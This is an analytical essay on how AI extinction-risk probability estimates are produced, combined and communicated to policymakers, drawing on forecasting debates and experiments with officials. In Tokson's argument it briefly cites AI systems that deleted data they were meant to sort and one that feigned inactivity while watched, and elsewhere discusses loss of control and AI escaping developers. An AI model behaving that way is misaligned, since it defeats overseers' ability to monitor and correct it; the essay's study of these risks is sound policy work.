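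Forecasters can deduce a probability from a reliable model when they have no past cases to count. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but astronomers have records of thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from the relation between size and frequency. They can then use physics to estimate how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin agriculture. Attempts to model AI have started from guesses about how much computation a human brain performs. Even if those guesses are right, they don't show whether people would lose control of AI. A commenter on the essay added that an asteroid estimate has a natural baseline, the outcome if nobody deflects the asteroid, while AI has none because companies already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them.

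That leaves subjective estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as guesses. In the tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%, and the written reasons contained speculation anyone might offer. People sometimes trust forecasters for their track record rather than their explanations, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record can't show whether someone exaggerates very small risks. They imagine a forecaster F who knows the true probability of every event, and a forecaster G who gives the same probabilities as F but never goes below 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, F needs on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of outscoring G under the logarithmic rule, a common way of scoring forecasts.

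This argument is weaker than it looks because it assumes that F and G answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, their scores differ only on events whose true probability is below 1%, and most of the noise cancels out. By a similar calculation, about 100,000 forecasts would then be enough, or roughly a thousand if every question were about such rare events. A tournament of that size would be laborious but possible. It could identify people who exaggerate the probability of ordinary rare events, but it couldn't show that forecasters' skill on those events extends to AI, which is again the problem of comparison cases.

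Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the figures are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and a high p(doom) has become a sign of commitment in parts of the safety community. Scoring rules may also raise the estimates, since the logarithmic rule imposes an infinite penalty on a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens. Policymakers may also misread the figures. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%.

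They do not give the same attention to reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they hold that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a political principle, and it doesn't follow from the weakness of the estimates. The essay also asserts that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase existential risk. Another commenter noted that this is hard to reconcile with the rest of the argument, because it is also a judgement about an unprecedented event.

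### Tokson's reply and the later exchange

Tokson answers that experts can estimate the risk by breaking it into three parts that have precedents. The first is that AI surpasses human abilities, and he notes that machines already outperform people at many narrow tasks. The second is that such an AI has goals that conflict with ours. He cites a system that was supposed to sort data quickly but deleted it, and another that pretended to be inactive while researchers were watching. The third is that a more capable species drives a less capable one extinct, as humans and invasive animals have repeatedly done. He says that multiplying the three probabilities gives an estimate of extinction risk.

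Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened, but the uncertainty compounds. Suppose an expert puts the first step between 50% and 90%, the second between 10% and 50%, and the third between 5% and 50%. The product ranges from 0.25% to 22.5%, a ninetyfold difference. The precedents are also weakest where they matter most, since a program that deletes a file is little evidence of how often a far more capable system would turn on people. *The Economics of p(doom)* splits the risk into four components and reports that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had elicited expert estimates of them. It therefore picks component values that reproduce the experts' overall figures. This reverses the method Tokson recommends and can't show that the overall figures are sound.

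Tokson also says that a majority of AI experts give at least a 10% probability to extinction or its equivalent. In the large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the share who gave at least 10% ranged from 38% to 51% depending on the question, so the claim holds for only some ways of asking.

His other argument is that governments have regulated climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact probabilities, though he admits that AI is more uncertain than any of these. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* likewise treats scarce information as normal for emerging technologies. Even the Cosmos Institute essay, which calls p(doom) untestable, observes that governments fund pandemic preparedness without a headline figure for the next pandemic. These precedents are a good answer to anyone who would put off all regulation until the risk can be quantified,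 but Narayanan and Kapoor don't hold that view. They want governments to adopt policies that help across a range of estimates, including very low ones.

A little arithmetic shows how far that takes a legislature. Let a catastrophe cost 100, and consider three invented measures. A reporting duty costs 0.01 and cuts the risk by a tenth, a licensing system costs 0.5 and cuts it by half, and a halt costs 20 and removes it. Each is worth adopting if

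p > cost / (100 × share of the risk removed)

which gives thresholds of 0.1%, 1% and 20%. The median superforecaster, at 0.38%, and the median AI expert, at 3%, would both accept the reporting duty and reject the halt. They would disagree only about licensing. An official can therefore settle some questions without deciding whose p(doom) is right, as long as the cost and the effect of each measure are clearer than the risk itself. For a halt or a licensing system they often aren't.

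Narayanan and Kapoor later extended their argument to the effects of policy in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), writing that it is uncertain whether restricting AI would help or harm. Keeping powerful models in a few hands might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals that conflict with human interests, a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could establish whether it is. They give the example of the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 had a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 until further measurements resolved the matter. But astronomers knew the date of the possible impact and had seven years to take measurements. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that anyone can separate out speculative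 risks and give them lower priority.

By May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan had moved closer to Tokson on modest measures. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they accept that precaution is sometimes warranted, but they want a stronger justification for it than for rules that respond to demonstrated harm. They require an even stronger one if a measure burdens people who didn't cause the harm or bypasses the normal legislative process. They ask for relatively little justification for voluntary testing before a model's release, and much more for government approval of each new model. Their view of the probability estimates hasn't changed. In 2026 they republished their essay in AI as Normal Technology as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, and in a new introduction they call the latest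 estimates no more rigorous than those of 2024.

### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn would still ask witnesses for probabilities, but his two questions about the evidence for and against a catastrophe add two quantities, which he calls Belief and Plausibility. He explains them with a six-sided die that has three visible sides, one with a star and two blank, and three hidden sides. Belief measures how strongly the evidence supports a star on the next roll. It is 1/6, because only one side certainly has a star. Plausibility measures how far the evidence leaves a star possible, and it is 4/6 because two sides certainly lack one. Someone who has to give a single probability might assume that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones and say 1/3. The gap between Belief and Plausibility is 3/6, the share of sides that are hidden.

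Belief and Plausibility also apply to the shares an expert assigns to certainty in catastrophe, certainty in no catastrophe, and ignorance. Belief is the share assigned to certainty in catastrophe, and Plausibility is one minus the share assigned to certainty in no catastrophe.

| Shares | Probability | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Die: [1/6, 2/6, 3/6] | 33% | 17% | 67% |
| Expert with no ignorance: [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
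| Expert with almost total ignorance: [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 25% | 0.1% | 99.7% |

A minister who also sees Belief and Plausibility can tell the two experts apart.

Lohn also shows that two experts can agree on how much evidence there is that catastrophe will happen and still give very different probabilities. A sceptic with shares of [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] arrives at 0.1%, and a worried expert with [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] arrives at 25%. They have the same Belief but differ over how much evidence there is that catastrophe won't happen, so a committee should ask them about that evidence.

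The resulting probability, however, depends on how the shares are converted. Lohn's formula leaves out the ignorance share, but another common convention splits it evenly between the two outcomes. Under that convention, the expert with no ignorance stays at 25%, while the other moves to 49.9%. Lohn's formula also gives strange results at the extremes. He suggests that some experts who say "25%" may really mean [0.25, 0, 0.75], or some evidence for catastrophe, none against it, and the rest ignorance. The formula converts those shares into a probability of 100%.

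Combining experts' estimates requires further choices. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and another is 20% certain. Lohn first has to decide what the remaining 85% and 80% represent. If they represent certainty that no catastrophe will occur, he multiplies the experts' shares, which gives 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 for catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 for no catastrophe. The other 0.29 is conflict between the experts. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the other two values to total 1, while Yager's rule counts it as ignorance. A third method, logarithmic pooling, is closer to an average and suits experts who interpret the same evidence differently.

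| What the remainder stands for | Method | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, but the experts are only 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| The same | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
| The same | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

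The 4.2% in the second row is lower than either expert's own figure because Dempster's rule treats their judgments as independent evidence, and each expert assigns most of the probability to no catastrophe. AI experts read many of the same papers, so their judgments are not independent. Logarithmic pooling of the same shares gives about 17%. An analyst who gives a minister either figure has made an assumption about the experts that the minister can't see.

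Lohn admits that the rules can produce paradoxes. A famous one, from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, can be adapted to AI. Suppose one expert is 99% sure that a catastrophe would come from a cyberattack, another is 99% sure that it would come from loss of control, and each gives the remaining 1% to a biological weapon. Combining their views with Dempster's rule gives complete certainty that it would be a biological weapon, because that is the only cause both experts consider possible. Lohn also concedes that Belief and Plausibility may prove less accurate than probabilities, which analysts have more practice in estimating. His main aim is clearer communication, but his brief describes the 25% estimate as the chance of existential catastrophe in one place and of extinction in another.

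A bigger difficulty for policy is that Plausibility rises with ignorance. A witness who knows nothing about AI should give catastrophe a Plausibility of 100%, and a witness who knows nothing about aliens should do the same for an alien invasion. Lohn expects that "alarmingly large" Plausibility figures may motivate more aggressive policy, but a high figure would be a poor reason to act unless officials also look at Belief. His two questions are still worth asking, and a committee can ask them without the combination rules.

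### Words, scales, ranges and scenarios

Witnesses who distrust numbers can use words, but readers disagree about what the words mean. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior analyst responsible for the estimate, meant a probability of about 65%. When he asked colleagues who had approved the wording what they had meant, their answers ran from 20% to 80%. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, later described a test in which 23 NATO officers assigned percentages to such phrases. The officers broadly agreed on "better than even" but differed widely on other phrases. Warnings about AI rely heavily on "could" and "may", which are compatible with almost any probability above zero.

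Official scales are meant to solve this by tying each term to a range of probabilities. The IPCC and the US intelligence community have each adopted one, but the ranges differ.

| Term | IPCC | US intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Lowest term on the scale | 0–1% | 1–5% |

Readers often ignore the definitions. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues gave members of the public sentences from IPCC reports, first in the United States and later in 24 countries. People tended to read the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, taking "very likely" to mean a lower probability and "very unlikely" a higher one. Printing the numerical range beside the word brought their answers closer to the definition. This would probably help in reports on AI risk too, since the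 finding concerns how people read ordinary words.

The scales suit AI less well because they have few terms for small probabilities. A 3% chance of human extinction is "very unlikely" in IPCC language, which could lead an official to dismiss it. The lowest IPCC term covers both the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% and a chance of one in a billion, although the first might justify a costly safeguard and the second would not.

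Confidence levels describe the basis for a judgement. The IPCC derives them from the quality of the evidence and the agreement among studies, and US intelligence analysts use high, moderate and low. The usual misreading is to take "low confidence" to mean "improbable", so US intelligence standards forbid analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The IPCC's 2021 report is a useful model for AI. It said that sea level rise of nearly two metres by 2100 could not be ruled out if emissions were very high, but with low confidence because scientists understand ice sheets poorly. A single label still doesn't separate three things that the researchers Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser distinguish: the soundness of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how far new information could shift the estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI estimates do badly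 on the first two, but for a minister deciding whether to wait, the third may matter most.

Readers can easily mistake the ends of a range such as "0.25% to 12%" for limits, even though a range looks more honest than a single figure. In the tournament, a quarter of the AI experts gave estimates below that range and a quarter gave estimates above it. Readers may also take the midpoint, about 6%, as the best guess, when the median was about 3%. A range can reflect one person's doubt or disagreement among many people who each feel sure, so it needs to be labelled accordingly.

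Officials can learn from scenarios what could happen and where they might intervene, which they can't learn from a percentage. *Dark Speculation* proposes that analysts systematically write and refine catastrophic scenarios and combine them with quantitative estimates, partly because people otherwise expect only the kinds of disaster they have already seen. But a detailed story seems more probable than a vague one. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that diplomatic relations with the United States would then break down. They asked another group how likely a break in relations was for any reason. The first group's estimate was more than three times as high, even though a break for any reason must be at least as likely as a break after an invasion. A detailed account of how an AI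 escapes its developers could mislead a committee in the same way.

Some forecasters now ask about smaller harms as well. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, in which AI systems estimate the chance that AI will cause losses of various sizes, from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance of the largest loss below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. Nobody can check those two figures soon, but the estimates for smaller losses can be tested within a few years. Those estimates will be a useful guide to catastrophe only if it shares causes with the smaller accidents.

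## How do officials react to uncertain expert advice?

Officials can use decision theory to judge when doubt is a good reason to wait. Few experiments have tested whether they behave that way, because ministers and negotiators seldom have time to take part. Researchers have mostly recruited officials where they already gather, at climate summits and at colleges that train future senior military officers. None of the experiments below concerned AI. One field experiment did approach American state legislators about AI, but it compared kinds of message rather than degrees of doubt.

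### How far a forecast moves an official's beliefs

*COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts* (Bosetti, Weber and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with 217 policymakers at the 2015 UN climate conference in Paris. About half were negotiators, and eight led their delegations. The interviewers first asked each policymaker for the probability that the world would warm by less than 2°C, 2 to 3°C, 3 to 4°C and more than 4°C by 2100 if every country kept its climate pledges. They then showed each policymaker one possible path for emissions after 2030, with the warming that 30 climate models predicted for it, and asked for the four probabilities again.

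Of these policymakers, 19% adopted the models' forecast almost exactly, 61% moved towards it, and 18% did not change their answers. Most of the movement was small. Bosetti and colleagues measured the gap between each policymaker's four probabilities and the forecast's four as the square root of the summed squared differences. The average gap fell from 0.41 before policymakers saw the forecast to 0.32 afterwards, a drop of about a fifth.

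Some of this reluctance may have been reasonable. In the journal version, Bosetti and colleagues acknowledge that people who knew of controversies over the forecast could justifiably give their own views more weight. Others may have doubted that emissions would follow the assumed path, although the interviewers had told them to take it as given. But 113 business students in a mock climate negotiation, who started from similar beliefs, moved further toward the forecast. In any one temperature range, they were about 20 percentage points more likely than the policymakers to end up closer to it.

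The policymakers were more confident in their first answers than the students were (a median of 5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4). Those who were more confident generally changed their answers less. Negotiators also changed their answers less than the other policymakers, perhaps because they were reluctant to depart from their country's position. A legislator who has already spoken for or against an AI bill is in a similar situation.

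Each policymaker saw the forecast in one of three charts. The plainest showed a box covering the central 90% of the models' predictions, with a line at the mean. Another added a dot for each model outside the box, and the most detailed had a dot for every model. The most detailed chart made policymakers more likely to move their estimates closer to the forecast in a given temperature range, by roughly 12 to 19 percentage points depending on the analysis. It had no significant effect on the students. The policymaker result is fragile, because it disappears on the other measures of movement the researchers tried. The detailed chart also did no better than the others for warming of more than 4°C, the range that most resembles a catastrophe.

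If a report on AI copied the detailed chart by plotting every expert's estimate of the risk, officials would mainly learn that the experts disagree. The climate models were all estimating the same physical response, while AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction range from well below 1% to far above 10%. The Paris interviews also measured only beliefs, so they can't show whether officials whose beliefs moved towards the forecast became more willing to act on it.

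*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville, 2023) reports an experiment at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops on evaluating development programmes. Policymakers paid too little attention to the width of confidence intervals and gave more weight to good news than to bad. If officials read AI estimates in the same way, they may remember an expert's 3% estimate but overlook the wide range around it. The analogy is loose, since a confidence interval around the effect of a school programme comes from data, while a range for the risk of extinction comes from expert guesses.

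Officials are often too confident in their first answers. Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analyses 63,130 judgements by 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. In surveys at four military colleges between 2015 and 2023, they judged how likely each of 30 to 40 statements was to be true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements that the officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true 57% of the time, and those they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. About two-thirds of the officials would have scored better by answering 50% to every question.

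Friedman gave a random group of officials a warning about how overconfident earlier groups had been, which took about two minutes to read and slightly improved their accuracy. Their average Brier score (the squared gap between the stated probability and the truth, so lower is better) was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for officials who had no warning. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.250, so even the officials with the warning did worse on average than someone who claimed to know nothing.

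Friedman also found that officials lean towards believing whatever statement they are judging. He asked half of a group how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half the reverse. Across 280 questions of this kind, the average answers to the two versions added up to 110%, when they should have totalled at most 100%. A committee would therefore do well to ask both how likely people are to lose control of AI and how likely they are to keep it, since asking only the first may lead to a higher estimate of the risk than asking only the second.

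These were quick answers to a survey, and officials may do better when they take their time. Friedman cites an analysis by David Mandel and Alan Barnes of 1,514 forecasts that Canadian intelligence analysts made at work, which found that the analysts were underconfident. His advice to treat an unlikely event as closer to 40% than to 10% is also specific to the survey, where many of the statements that officials thought unlikely were true. It would be absurd to apply it to human extinction. The general tendency toward overconfidence probably does carry over. An official who comes to a hearing on AI already sure of the answer, in either direction, is likely to be too sure and to leave with much the same view.

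### Do officials dislike unknown probabilities?

Officials who accept that the probability of catastrophe is unknown might favour precaution because they are averse to ambiguity. Berger and Bosetti (2020), in *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, tested for this aversion among 80 policymakers from 49 countries at the same Paris conference. Most were senior civil servants involved in the negotiations.

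The policymakers chose between pairs of urns that held red and black balls, and won money if they correctly guessed the colour of a ball drawn from the urn they chose. For one urn, they knew the number of balls of each colour. For another, a coin toss decided the numbers. For a third, they had only separate assessments of the contents from two "experts". The policymakers generally preferred known probabilities to unknown ones.

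To see why this is puzzling, suppose one expert says that 30% of the balls in an urn are red and another says 70%. Someone who trusts them equally can average the two and put the chance of red at 50%, the same as for an urn known to be half red and half black, so they should not care which urn they bet on. *Ellsberg Re-revisited* (Berger and Bosetti, 2016), an earlier version of the work, reports that most participants combined the probabilities when an objective chance such as a coin toss lay behind the urn, but not when the uncertainty was a matter of judgement. They could evidently do the calculation but treated doubt about the experts' judgement as different from chance.

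Todesco, in *Policy Makers React to Ambiguity Like Other Humans Do*, an article for Bosetti's university, says that the policymakers did not act rationally. Bosetti says in the same article that they did not behave irrationally or miscalculate, and economists still disagree about which description is right. The policymakers' attitude to ambiguity seems to be widespread. University students showed it too, and it did not depend on the policymakers' country of origin or skill with numbers, although both affected how they handled the coin toss.

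Berger and Bosetti note that in economic models of climate change, ambiguity aversion leads to stricter environmental policy. The same reasoning works for AI if only the danger is ambiguous. Take again the two equally credible estimates of 1% and 19%, with an average expected loss of 10. An official who goes by the average would reject a law that removed the risk at a cost of 12. An official who dislikes ambiguity gives the worse estimate more weight. If that weight is two-thirds, the expected loss is

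(2/3 × 19) + (1/3 × 1) = 13

and the law is now worth its cost.

But the cost of AI regulation is disputed as well. Suppose one economist says the law will cost 3 and another says 21. The average is still 12, but the same cautious official now counts the cost as

(2/3 × 21) + (1/3 × 3) = 15

and rejects the law after all. Ambiguity aversion therefore favours regulation only if officials find the danger more ambiguous than the remedy. A reporting duty passes that test easily because its costs are fairly predictable. For a halt to AI development, nobody can say with much assurance how large either side of the comparison is.

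The urn bets involved small stakes and no public blame, and Berger and Bosetti concede that there is little evidence on how well such bets predict behaviour elsewhere. The policymakers also had to pick one of the two urns, whereas a legislature can do nothing.

### Numbers, words and a risky operation

Security officials face decisions of that second kind, in which someone proposes an operation and they can approve it, reject it or wait. Intelligence agencies have traditionally described the odds to them in words, partly because of a fear that a number makes a guess look scientific and so emboldens the reader. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), tested whether this happens with 407 officials at two American military colleges.

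A group of 199 officials read about a plan to rescue three American aid workers from ISIS. Half of the descriptions gave the odds in words and half gave them in numbers. The hostages were "likely" (65%) to be at a certain compound. If they were there, special forces were "very likely" (80%) to bring them out alive. There was an "even chance" (50%) that ISIS would wound or kill American soldiers.

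Reading numbers instead of words made officials more cautious. Average support for the raid was 5.33 on a seven-point scale among those who read the words and 4.52 among those who read the numbers. Support for waiting for more information was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. Both differences are slightly under half a standard deviation, a moderate effect.

The other 208 officials considered the hostage rescue, a drone strike and a plan to aid local security forces. Each scenario came in an optimistic, neutral or pessimistic version, and the rescue described above was the neutral one. Numbers lowered these officials' support for the neutral rescue by 0.92, but the average change across all the scenarios was only 0.10, which could easily be due to chance. The evidence that numbers reduce officials' support therefore comes almost entirely from one hostage-rescue scenario. In a larger online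 sample of the public, support fell by an average of 0.45.

Friedman and colleagues leave open why numbers had this effect. Perhaps people can multiply numbers but not words. A "likely" step followed by a "very likely" one sounds probable overall, but if those words mean 65% and 80%, the chance of both is only 52%. If so, this matters for AI, because warnings about loss of control usually describe a chain of steps. A witness may say that AI will probably surpass human abilities, that its goals could well conflict with ours, and that people might then fail to stop it. That sounds alarming, but if the witness means 70%, 30% and 20%, the chance of all three is about 4%. An official might find 4% less frightening than the words, even though a 4% risk could justify a great deal of precaution.

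In a second experiment, the 208 officials estimated probabilities for questions on foreign affairs, some in percentages and some by choosing from seven phrases. The percentage estimates were 14% less accurate, mainly because people who gave them chose extreme values too readily. The difference was not significant among the better-performing half of the officials. Like the officials, AI researchers are not trained forecasters, so some of them may convey their views more accurately with a defined phrase than with a percentage.

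Friedman and colleagues warn that their findings don't apply directly outside national security. The main obstacle to applying them to AI is that their probabilities were mostly for whether an operation would succeed, while a p(doom) is for what might happen if officials do nothing. They also didn't test probabilities below 35% in the neutral version of the rescue, and a minister may respond differently to 3%.

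### Thin evidence, disagreement and the prospect of learning more

Officials react differently to different kinds of uncertainty about a probability. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, surveyed 223 officials at the US National War College in 2016. Most were mid-career military officers, about a third were civilians, and 12% were officers from other countries. The officials considered a hostage rescue, a drone strike on a suspected terrorist leader, and air travel restrictions in response to a reported terrorist plot.

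Each scenario gave a probability, such as a 60% or 75% chance that the hostages were in a building, followed by three remarks on its basis: whether the analysts had little reliable evidence or a large amount, whether they disagreed significantly or minimally, and whether they expected their assessment to change substantially if they kept investigating. Friedman and Zeckhauser varied the probability and the remarks at random, so they could estimate the effect of each remark separately.

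Officials were more willing to approve an operation when the probability was more favourable, when the analysts agreed, and when the analysts did not expect to change their minds. The reliability of the evidence had a weaker effect on approval, and that effect narrowly missed statistical significance. Reliability mattered most for whether officials thought the decision would be hard to defend to the public. The officials in Vivalt and Coville's workshops who seemed to overlook the width of an interval might still have noticed doubt if someone had stated it in words.

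The officials also rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that decision makers should gather more information before choosing. Their average ratings depended on the combination of disagreement and the prospect of learning more.

| | Analysts' view could change with more study | Analysts' view unlikely to change |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts disagree significantly | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Analysts barely disagree | 5.19 | 4.31 |

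When analysts expected further study to be informative, officials wanted to wait whether or not the analysts disagreed. When analysts expected to learn little, disagreement among them raised officials' wish to wait by 0.70. Even when analysts agreed and expected to learn little, officials' average wish to wait was above the midpoint of the scale.

Friedman and Zeckhauser regard this two-step way of thinking as sensible, but it is only partly so. Waiting is useful if it might change the decision, and in the top right of the table the analysts themselves expected further study to change little. The best defence of the officials is that they can learn from a disagreement by asking about it, though they can do that without delaying the decision. Before the raid that killed Osama bin Laden in 2011, the head of the CIA team hunting him put the chance that he was in the suspected compound at 95%,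 and the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, put it at 60%. President Obama asked why they differed. Morell explained that the agency's mistakes over Iraq had made him wary of circumstantial evidence, and Obama learned more from this explanation than from either figure.

Loss of control over AI closely fits the top right of the table. Experts disagree about it a great deal, and AI experts and superforecasters in the 2022 forecasting tournament still held very different views after months of argument. If legislators react as these officers did, expert disagreement will make them want to wait even when nobody can say what they are waiting for. The experiment also suggests that witnesses could help by saying plainly whether another year of research is likely to change their estimates. Ordinary people can make such distinctions. When Friedman and Zeckhauser asked 1,000 online respondents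 to rate their own political forecasts for reliability, room for disagreement and openness to new information, the respondents gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time.

### The reactor at al-Kibar

Friedman and Zeckhauser describe a real decision that low analytic confidence seems to have strongly influenced. In 2007 the United States had reports that Syria was building a nuclear reactor at a site called al-Kibar. Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, recalls telling President George W. Bush that "of course" the reactor was part of a weapons programme. But his analysts could not find the programme's other parts, such as a plant to reprocess the fuel or any work on a weapon, so he could offer the judgement only with "low confidence". By Hayden's account, Bush answered that his policy of pre-emption required an imminent threat, that low confidence made an attack very hard to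 justify, and that the United States would not strike. Israel destroyed the reactor in an airstrike later that year.

Hayden had almost no doubt about what the reactor was for, so low confidence here did not mean low probability. It meant that he lacked evidence that would persuade someone who didn't share his assumptions, and Bush's rule for using force made that gap in the evidence decisive. Four years earlier, Bush had gone to war in Iraq after analysts judged with "high confidence" that the country was continuing and partly expanding its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. That judgement was badly wrong, and the experience may have made him more careful.

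The al-Kibar case is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the story comes from the man who gave the briefing and Bush had another good reason to hold back. Analysts thought the reactor was years away from producing material for a bomb, so the United States could keep watching with little risk. Before the bin Laden raid, the evidence about the compound was less reliable and the analysts agreed less, yet Obama ordered the raid. By the spring of 2011 the CIA had run out of ways to learn more, and every week of waiting gave bin Laden another chance to leave. Friedman and Zeckhauser think the decisive factor was that Obama could not expect to learn more by waiting. Low confidence probably stopped Bush from attacking al-Kibar because he had time to wait and his policy demanded a high standard of proof.

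Legislators working on AI also face standards of proof. The "probable consequence" test in the earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, for example, would have left as little room for low-confidence testimony as Bush's imminence rule did. But unlike with al-Kibar, legislators can't count on having years to monitor the danger, because nobody knows how close current systems are to a dangerous threshold. Nobody else is likely to remove the danger for them either.

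### Which option counts as the risky act?

In the security experiments, uncertainty made officials warier of the proposal and more eager for further information. In most of the scenarios, the proposal was an operation that could get people killed. With AI regulation, it is less clear which choice is the risky one. An official can see the law as the risk, because it might cripple an industry for no reason, or can see the release of a powerful model as the risk and the law as the safeguard.

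Asking for more information before deciding, as the War College officers did, can lead to either delay or precaution, depending on whether a company can release its model in the meantime. Suppose witnesses tell a committee there is a small chance that a new model would help someone make a biological weapon, but they have little solid evidence and disagree with one another. In a country where companies can release models freely, the committee must decide whether to pass a law against the release, and the model goes on sale while members wait for more information. If the company needs a licence instead, the committee must decide whether to grant one, and the model stays in the laboratory during the wait.

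Most countries are in the first committee's position on AI, because a company can release a new model without permission and a government that objects has to act. The simplest interpretation of the security experiments is therefore that expert doubt about AI will favour delay, at least for measures as drastic as a ban. Most countries treat medicines the opposite way. A company can't sell a new drug until a regulator approves it, so doubt about its safety keeps it off the market. Officials in such a system can act more cautiously without being more cautious by temperament.

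The air travel scenario gives a hint about how officials see protective measures when nobody has told them which option is the safe one. Restricting flights was a precaution against a terrorist plot that might not have been real. It drew the least support of the three proposals, averaging 2.7 out of 7, compared with 4.9 for the hostage rescue and 4.2 for the drone strike. These officers did not treat a restriction as the safe choice merely because its purpose was safety. But the scenarios differed in many ways, and a ban on flights disrupts many people's lives. Requiring a few large AI companies to test their models would disrupt far fewer, so it might well have drawn more support.

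Researchers could test the effect of defaults directly with a simple experiment. They could give officials identical evidence about an AI model, then ask half of them whether to approve its release and the other half whether to prohibit it. If the first group declined to approve the release and the second declined to prohibit it, the default would be influencing decisions more than the officials' views of the risk. Ideally the subjects would be legislators. Colonels are trained to judge operations, and climate negotiators answer to governments that have already settled their position, but legislators have to consider donors, party leaders and voters, who were absent from these experiments. Legislators also decide in groups, which may reduce individual biases or make them worse.

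AI also differs from the hostage rescue in a way that could favor precaution. In the experiments, gathering information was the alternative to acting. With AI, a government often has to act to get information, because the companies hold it and only a law can make them disclose it. An official who responds to doubt by wanting to know more therefore has a reason to vote for mandatory testing or incident reporting, even while opposing a licensing system because of the same lack of evidence. But the official could also commission another expert report, which would not require the companies to disclose anything.

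## Do experts lose influence when they admit doubt or disagree?

In experiments, people thought barely less of an expert who stated a range, but they often reacted badly when experts disagreed. Most of these experiments tested members of the public, using messages about climate change, health or official statistics. In a hearing on AI, an expert would be stating a range by putting the chance of catastrophe between 0.1% and 25%, whereas experts would be disagreeing if one said 0.1% and another said 25%.

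### Stating a range

In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) first tested 1,122 people, who read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a best estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), or a sentence saying there was some uncertainty and the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Everyone then rated the number and the writers of the report on seven-point scales.

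| Message | Trust in the number | Trust in the writers |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Best estimate and range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Best estimate and vague sentence | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Across four online experiments with 4,249 people, giving a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, a small drop that could have been chance, and left trust in the source almost unchanged. A vague sentence about uncertainty clearly did harm, lowering trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in the source by 0.21. Opponents of immigration trusted immigration figures less than supporters did, but admitting uncertainty affected the two groups similarly. In a test on the BBC News website, 1,531 readers of a real article trusted the unemployment rate just as much when it came with a range.

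*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries during the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants read that about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% lowered trust in the number by only 0.15 points out of seven and had no significant effect on trust in its source. The vague sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.26 points and trust in the source by 0.12. A second study, of 2,309 people in Britain, is closer to the AI case because it included a forecast of deaths in the coming week. A wide range around that forecast did not significantly lower trust.

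Warnings that a company "cannot rule out" a danger, or that nobody knows how likely it is, resemble the vague sentence. On this evidence, AI experts would keep more trust if they gave a range, and they should probably include a best estimate. Trust held up when van der Bles and colleagues reported a fall in unemployment of 116,000 with a range of 17,000 to 215,000, but it fell when they gave only the range. An AI expert's range, however, rests on judgement rather than data, and it may be far wider. The top of the unemployment range was about 13 times the bottom, while the top of a range from 0.1% to 25% is 250 times the bottom.

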